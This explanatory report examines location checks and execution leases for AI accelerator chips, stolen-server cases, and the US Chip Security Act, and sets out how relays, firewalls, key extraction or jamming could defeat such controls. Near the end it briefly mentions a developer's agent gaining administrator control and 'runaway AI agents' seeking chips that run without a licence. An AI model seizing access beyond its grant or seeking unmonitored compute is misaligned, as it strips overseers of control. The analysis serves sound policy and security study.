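The figure of about 3,900 km for ordinary 5G is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the two fastest replies out of 20,000. If the spread is measured from the fastest 1% instead, it is 29.15 milliseconds for ordinary 5G and 2.51 milliseconds for the low-latency design. The formula converts these to about 2,900 km and 250 km, so the low-latency design is still more than ten times better.

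In a more direct test, which simulated the relay itself on ordinary 5G, the landmark rejected 0.4% of replies relayed over 1,000 km, about half of those relayed over 1,500 km, and all of those relayed over 2,000 km. A relay from Shenzhen to Singapore would fail this test, although it would pass according to the formula. The formula is more pessimistic because it assumes that the cheat always gets the fastest possible reply, which hardly ever happens on ordinary 5G.

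5G CATS rejected 1% of replies at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km. Repeating the check makes it more sensitive. An honest chip should miss the cut-off about once in 1,000 attempts, so Rajaraman and colleagues flag any chip that misses nine or more times in 1,000. On the simulated timings, this rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, typically after 374 checks, and 14 of the 20 behind a 50 km relay. It flagged none of the 20 honest chips, but that sample is far too small to establish how often the rule would wrongly flag a chip.

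The landmark also needs to be reasonably close, because an honest reply over a long route can take as long as one from a more distant cheat with a perfect connection. In the simulation, a verifier up to 1,410 km from a 5G CATS chip could still detect a cheat 3,000 km away whose signals travelled at the full speed of light. With ordinary 5G, it could not detect such a cheat at any distance.

### What the simulation leaves out

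Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the chips rather than testing physical ones. Each simulated base station served one chip, 300 metres away, with a clear line of sight and no other traffic. A real base station might serve hundreds or thousands of chips inside a building full of metal cabinets, and the delay of their replies could vary much more.

The simulation also left out shorter transmission slots and slots reserved in advance for the chip's reply, both of which should make the real design faster. In a smaller trace of 20 checks, asking for permission to transmit took 2.27 of the typical 3.65 milliseconds, and reserved slots would remove that step. Some of the simulation's omissions improve its results and others worsen them, so the paper does not claim that a real system would do better or worse.

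It also does not test the defence against a fake base station. A cheat could set up his own radio and give it the identity of an approved one, so the verifier is supposed to compare the chip's answer with the phone company's records. If those records were late or incomplete, the verifier might take longer to notice that a chip had moved.

The result depends heavily on how the phone company sets up its network. With transmission slots of one millisecond rather than a quarter of a millisecond, the hidden distance rises from 260 km to 973 km. The verifier also has to learn the normal reply time at each site, and an owner who slowed the chip's replies while this was being measured could get a looser cut-off, which the researchers list as an open problem. The design also requires new chips, so it would not locate accelerators already in use.

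### Applying the check to a stolen server

The accelerators in a stolen server cannot reply to a landmark while the server is without power on a truck or in a warehouse. A separate tracker with its own battery is more useful at this stage, at least until a thief finds it. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) reports that American authorities have hidden such trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China.

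The server's new holder can run it without an internet connection. If he wants a connection, he can wipe the drives, install a fresh operating system and leave out Fleet Intelligence. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, an operator can disable or remove monitoring software that runs under his control. NVIDIA can insist that a cloud company install Fleet Intelligence, but it cannot require this of a thief. Buyers in China have another reason to avoid the software, because the country's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether such features could give Americans access to secure systems. NVIDIA denies that they could.

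Firmware is harder to remove than ordinary software, but a firewall can still block its messages to the landmarks. A 5G CATS chip would find no approved base station at the thief's site. The thief can keep using a chip that doesn't reply unless the chip needs regular permission to keep working, which is the purpose of execution leases.

The owner's best chance of detecting a stolen chip may come from a buyer who doesn't know it was stolen. An overseas cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence will send the chip's electronic identity to NVIDIA. NVIDIA could then check whether the chip was stolen, as it could during repairs. A rule meant to stop smuggling could therefore also make stolen servers harder to sell to legitimate cloud companies. It would do little to stop sales to buyers who can't lawfully purchase from NVIDIA, and they may be willing to pay the most.

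A dishonest buyer might try to pass the check by extracting the chip's secret key and putting a copy in a small computer near the landmark. The chip itself could then run anywhere. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose instead to recognise each chip by measurable differences in its hardware. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

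### A careless holder and a large circle

Some owners reveal their chips by accident. In October 2026, the security firm Lava reported finding more than 12,000 NVIDIA GPUs through monitoring pages that anyone on the internet could read. The pages showed each GPU's model and unique identifier. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, 4,724 of the GPUs, including 32 B300s, were at internet addresses that appeared to be in China.

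A theft victim who had recorded those identifiers could look for a match, as investigators in Brazil did with the serial number in an online advert. A match would be a lead rather than proof. Lava warned that traffic can pass through an address in China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that its findings did not show that anyone had broken export rules. An identifier on a web page also lacks the signature that a landmark would require.

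Timing could help test such a lead. Suppose a stolen chip's signed reply comes through an internet address in Dallas and reaches a landmark there within 3 milliseconds of the request. The chip must be within about 300 km by fibre, so police have a good reason to ask the internet provider which customer uses the address. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the address may be only a relay.

The timing result alone is much too imprecise for a search. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. A radius of 260 km, the hidden distance for 5G CATS, gives an area about the size of Great Britain. Extra landmarks can reduce the area and may show which country's police to contact, but they can't identify one warehouse among thousands.

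### What silence can tell the owner

If every accelerator in a data centre replies to a landmark every ten minutes and one stops replying, its last reply shows when it was disconnected to within about ten minutes. Staff then know which repair records and camera footage to check. This works only for servers already in use.

Some chips are always offline for ordinary reasons, so which chips stop replying, and when, is more informative than how many. If eight accelerators in one server stop together while every other server in the rack keeps replying, that suggests a problem with the server rather than the network.

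NVIDIA would find the same gap much harder to interpret, because from outside, a stolen server looks like one that a customer has switched off, moved or stopped monitoring. The owner knows about planned work and can rule out most of these explanations, so it makes sense to alert the owner first. For exported chips, CSET recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. Otherwise, investigators might not know whom to ask about a chip that stops replying.

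A new server that never starts replying is also suspicious. This would rarely help with a truck theft, because the buyer should notice the missing delivery sooner, but it would be more useful against diversion. OBON allegedly had dummy servers in storage while the real ones were in China. If new servers had been required to report within, say, 60 days, thousands of replies would have been overdue. The company could still have blamed delays in finding a building, but officials would have had a list of specific machines to ask about.

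Some honest owners deliberately keep their chips from replying to outside landmarks. RAND's highest security level, for example, calls for an isolated network. A developer could instead run a landmark inside the building. Over such short distances, the delay might vary by as little as 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), so only a relay of up to 5 km could go undetected. The check could then catch an insider who had moved a server to another town and connected it back to the building through a private line.

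Once an owner knows that a server is stolen, its continued failure to reply reveals almost nothing, because its eight accelerators would send no reply whether they were in a shipping container or running an open-weight model behind a firewall.

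## The Chip Security Act and chips that need a licence to run

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would make companies check that AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in countries such as China. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. The checks could reveal that a chip had gone missing, but they would not stop it from working. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, plans another bill for 2027 that would stop missing chips from working by requiring advanced chips to have a valid licence before they run.

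### Two versions of the bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version in June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which leaves more decisions to the Commerce Department.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
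| What an exported chip needs | A way to verify its location | A way to verify that nobody has diverted it to a "destination of concern" |
| Reports to the government | Licensed exporters must report a chip in the wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip |
| Theft | Named among the dangers to exported chips | Not mentioned |
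| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips work | No duty to require a "kill switch" |

The June version covers accelerators in certain export-control categories and the computers that contain them. It excludes ordinary processors, network-switch chips and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. It would therefore probably not cover gaming cards, although enough of them linked together can hold a large model. The destinations of concern are the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and any others the Commerce Department adds.

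A company might be able to comply without tracking its chips electronically. The June version of the bill lists three acceptable checks: someone can periodically inspect or count the chips at the approved site, a US-based company that controls the chips can certify that they are all there, or the chips can send timed replies to a landmark server. Commerce may accept other methods, and may set stricter rules for riskier countries or customers. If Commerce accepted inspections or counts everywhere, a buyer could try to pass them with dummy servers, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

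Under the June version, Commerce decides whether to impose a reporting duty at all, and must allow a reasonable time to repair a faulty check before a report is due. This is looser than the duty described in a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which says chipmakers would have to track their chips and notify the government if they suspected diversion. Commerce must also determine who has to comply, but companies that only manufacture other firms' designs are exempt.

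### Does it cover stolen chips?

The June version's requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States, so they would not have covered the six pallets of NVIDIA hardware that disappeared between Oakland and Texas. Export law would apply if the thieves took the hardware abroad, but they would be unlikely to arrange a location check.

The Chip Security Act could help with a theft in another country. Suppose someone steals a server that an American company supplied to a data centre in Malaysia. If the server is missing at the next stock check, or stops replying to the landmark server used to check its location, its owner can no longer confirm that it has not gone to China. The owner might therefore have to report it, even if the thief has only moved it across town. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, which investigators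 could check when they recover a chip.

Commerce would also have to study further protections. The 2025 version gave it a year to examine how to prevent tampering, how to check what a chip is computing, and how to alter illicitly acquired chips. The June version allows two years, followed by three annual updates. It keeps tampering but no longer names the other two topics, and it adds a general category of ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation". Commerce could still study stolen chips under that category, but would not have to.

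### From Cotton's bill to the defence bill

Eight House members introduced their own version a week after Cotton's, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). By July, a draft filed with the House Rules Committee included inspections and company certificates as alternatives to timed replies. In August 2025, Huizenga tried and failed to add the bill to that year's defence legislation.

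The Chip Security Act moved faster in 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By mid-July it was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill passed by the full House with a Senate bill that had only passed committee.

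Negotiators then had to agree on a single defence bill. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose consent they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. When she reported this the next day, the final text was not yet public and Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the three measures had changed very little, so the June version is probably a good guide to the Chip Security Act's contents.

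If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, Commerce would have until July 2027 to recommend checks and until December 2027 to issue a final rule. Any stronger measures from the later studies could take until the end of 2030.

### The case for tracking and the industry's doubts

The sponsors want officials to know where a chip ends up after its sale is approved. They also argue that reliable checks would let the United States export more freely to friendly countries, because officials would have less reason to fear smuggling.

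The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. Foster says NVIDIA privately told him it could meet the requirements, but he did not ask why it had not adopted such tools voluntarily, Infobae reports. In October NVIDIA avoided MIT Technology Review's questions about the subject and said instead that the known diversion of American chips was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

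Cost is a weaker objection. In September 2026 CSET found that timed replies were the cheapest of the options it compared, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade, according to Infobae. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

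The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. That figure leaves out what NVIDIA and other exporters would spend on the checks. Ten people could not inspect many data centres, so the companies would have to do most of the checking.

Other trade groups point out that some data centres have no outside network connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, says these sites could use inspections or certificates instead. That would address the practical problem, but some of the most sensitive sites would go back to methods that rely on people's honesty.

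### Megaspeed and NVIDIA's change of course

A scandal did much to speed the bill's progress in late 2026. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a large NVIDIA customer, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling to China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied NVIDIA's board. This chronology is from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

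Megaspeed says it has complied with export rules and will cooperate with investigators. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Foster said the allegations had won the bill more support among his colleagues, though they do not show whether location checks work.

On 30 November, three days before Huang appeared before Scott's committee, NVIDIA announced that it would require overseas AI cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company disclosed no penalty for refusing.

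A company that requires its customers to report their chips' locations would struggle to argue that location reporting is infeasible. Without a penalty, though, customers' compliance depends on how much they want their next delivery.

### A chip that needs permission

Foster's original plan, Reuters reported in May 2025, was to track chips and prevent them from starting without a proper licence. Of these two measures, the Chip Security Act requires only tracking. According to Infobae, his next bill would revive the other by making each advanced processor verify its licence before going online.

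He has not published the details, but engineers have proposed ways to build such a chip. In PowerCATS, which times a chip's replies over electric power lines, the chip needs a secret key to decrypt its startup software. If the chip fails a location check, it overwrites the key and can never start again.

5G CATS, the design with a mobile radio beside the accelerator, replaces this with an execution lease, a short-lived signed permission to compute. Rajaraman and colleagues describe the cycle roughly as follows:

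1. A verifier sends the chip a challenge at an unpredictable moment.
2. The chip replies, and the verifier checks its identity, its base station and the delay.
3. If everything is in order, the verifier sends a signed lease with an expiry time.
4. A circuit in the chip's package allows computing only while the lease is valid.
5. When the lease runs out the chip stops, and it starts again once it passes another check.

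The long-term keys stay intact throughout. Blocking the radio does not help a thief, because a chip that receives no challenges gets no new lease.

| Event | Key erasure | Execution lease |
|---|---|---|
| An honest chip misses one check | It can never start again | At worst, it pauses until it passes another check |
| A thief installs the chip somewhere unapproved | It can never start again | It does not compute there |
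| Police return the chip to its owner | It is still useless | It works again after passing a check |
| The checking service breaks down | Chips that fail checks are lost for good | Chips pause until the service returns |

### What one missed check costs

In 5G CATS about one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. That sounds harmless until one multiplies it by a data centre.

Suppose 10,000 accelerators each face a check every ten minutes. Together they send 1.44 million replies a day, of which about 1,440 are late. Under key erasure, around 1,340 chips would miss at least one check on the first day and never start again. A looser time limit would save most of them, but it would also let a cheater hide a chip farther away.

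With leases, a late reply stops a chip for at most one lease period. In the simulation, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. Even a stop that short could be too long for a training run, because thousands of accelerators work in step and one stopped chip can hold up the rest. If each lease lasted only until the next check, some chip in this data centre would stop about once a minute.

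A longer lease mostly solves the problem. If it lasted 30 minutes and the chip tried to renew it every ten, the chip would stop only after three failures in a row. Should late replies be independent of one another, the chance of that is one in a billion each time:

expected stops per day = 1,440,000 × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0014

That is about one stop every two years for the whole data centre. In practice, late replies often arrive together, because a network fault affects every chip at once.

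The same problem affects the rule that flags a chip for missing nine of its last 1,000 checks. A chip that hasn't been smuggled should trip the rule only about once in a million periods of 1,000 checks. But at one check every ten minutes, a 90-minute network fault would make every chip in the building miss nine. The verifier would have to rule out a shared fault before treating 10,000 chips as smuggled. Rajaraman and colleagues let whoever runs the system decide how to respond to a flag and how long the lease should last.

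### What happens to a stolen chip

If a thief steals a server with 30-minute leases, it will not compute when he plugs it in at his workshop, because there is no approved base station there and no new lease arrives. A new chip stolen from a truck would not run either, as long as the factory shipped it without a lease.

With a lease as long as a week, a thief who installed the server in two days could use it for the other five. A designer could prevent this by making the chip discard its lease whenever it loses power, since almost any physical theft involves unplugging the machine. But after a power cut, an honest data centre couldn't restart unless the checking service was available.

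The thief could instead relay the checks through an approved site, perhaps with help from someone inside. In the simulation, a chip behind a 150 km relay missed 27% of its checks. Such a chip would keep computing most of the time, but would reach nine misses after about 33 checks, or five and a half hours. A 50 km relay might go undetected. A better defence against a nearby thief is for the verifier to keep a list of stolen chips and refuse to renew their leases. This requires somebody to report the theft, which took two weeks in Oakland.

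This assumes that nobody can open the chip's package and bypass the circuit. It also assumes that the signing key stays secret, because anyone who had it could issue leases to stolen chips. 5G CATS exists only as a simulation, so nobody has tested either assumption on it.

Leases would not have stopped ROME from mining cryptocurrency or criminals from using exposed model servers, because a lease controls where a chip runs, or for whom, but not what it computes. The chips in those cases were in the right place, and their owners could have renewed every lease.

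### Who holds the switch?

NVIDIA objects to any remote means of disabling its chips and has campaigned explicitly against kill switches. In August 2025 it argued that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because any hidden way in is a weakness that others may find (Taipei Times, 2025).

If one service renewed the leases for half the world's accelerators, its failure would stop all of them. An attacker might be able to stop chips without stealing the signing key, either by flooding the service with traffic or by jamming the radio in a single data centre. Cargo thieves already own jammers. Foreign governments might also hesitate to buy chips that the US government could turn off in a dispute.

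In defending the Chip Security Act, the Action Fund stresses that software for timed replies could not slow or stop a chip, even one that had moved. It also says the bill forbids kill switches, which is an overstatement. The June version only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring kill switches, or physical changes to chips for location checks. This defence works only because the Act would not require chips to have a licence to run, so Foster will need a different one.

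If the design of the lease system is published, outsiders can look for flaws in it. An outage might interrupt work for hours, but the chips would still be usable afterwards. If several independent services issued leases, no single failure would stop everything, although each extra service would be another place from which to steal a signing key. Longer leases would also help. A data centre that renewed week-long leases every day could keep running through a six-day outage.

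A simpler way to protect chips from theft is to let their owner control the lock. A developer could issue leases from a server inside its own building, and a chip that left the building would stop working. Neither NVIDIA nor the government could turn the chip off. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". This would not work against smuggling, because in that case the owner is the person breaking the rules. But the victim of a theft wants the chip to stop working, so a voluntary lock would protect hardware inside the United States without any new law.

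An owner-run lock also suits the isolated networks that RAND recommends for the most sensitive models, but it would need protection from the developer's own agents. Without that protection, an agent that gained administrator control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might be able to issue leases or stop every other machine in the building.

### Chips already sold

5G CATS needs a radio and a locking circuit inside the accelerator's package, so it cannot protect any chip sold so far. A firmware update might add a simpler lease to existing accelerators. The lawful owner could install it, but smugglers would have no reason to, and someone who stole an updated chip might try to reload the old firmware. To prevent this, the chip would have to refuse older versions, which it could do only if its maker had built in that ability.

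The Chip Security Act covers some older chips because it also applies when a chip changes hands within a foreign country or moves from one foreign country to another. Honest sellers would then have to arrange the checks, but smuggled chips would still go unchecked.

A licensing rule would also make chips that run without a licence more valuable. If every accelerator made after 2028 needed a licence to run, smugglers and runaway AI agents would seek out older ones. The servers transported on American roads today contain these older chips, and stealing them would become more attractive until newer chips far outperformed them.
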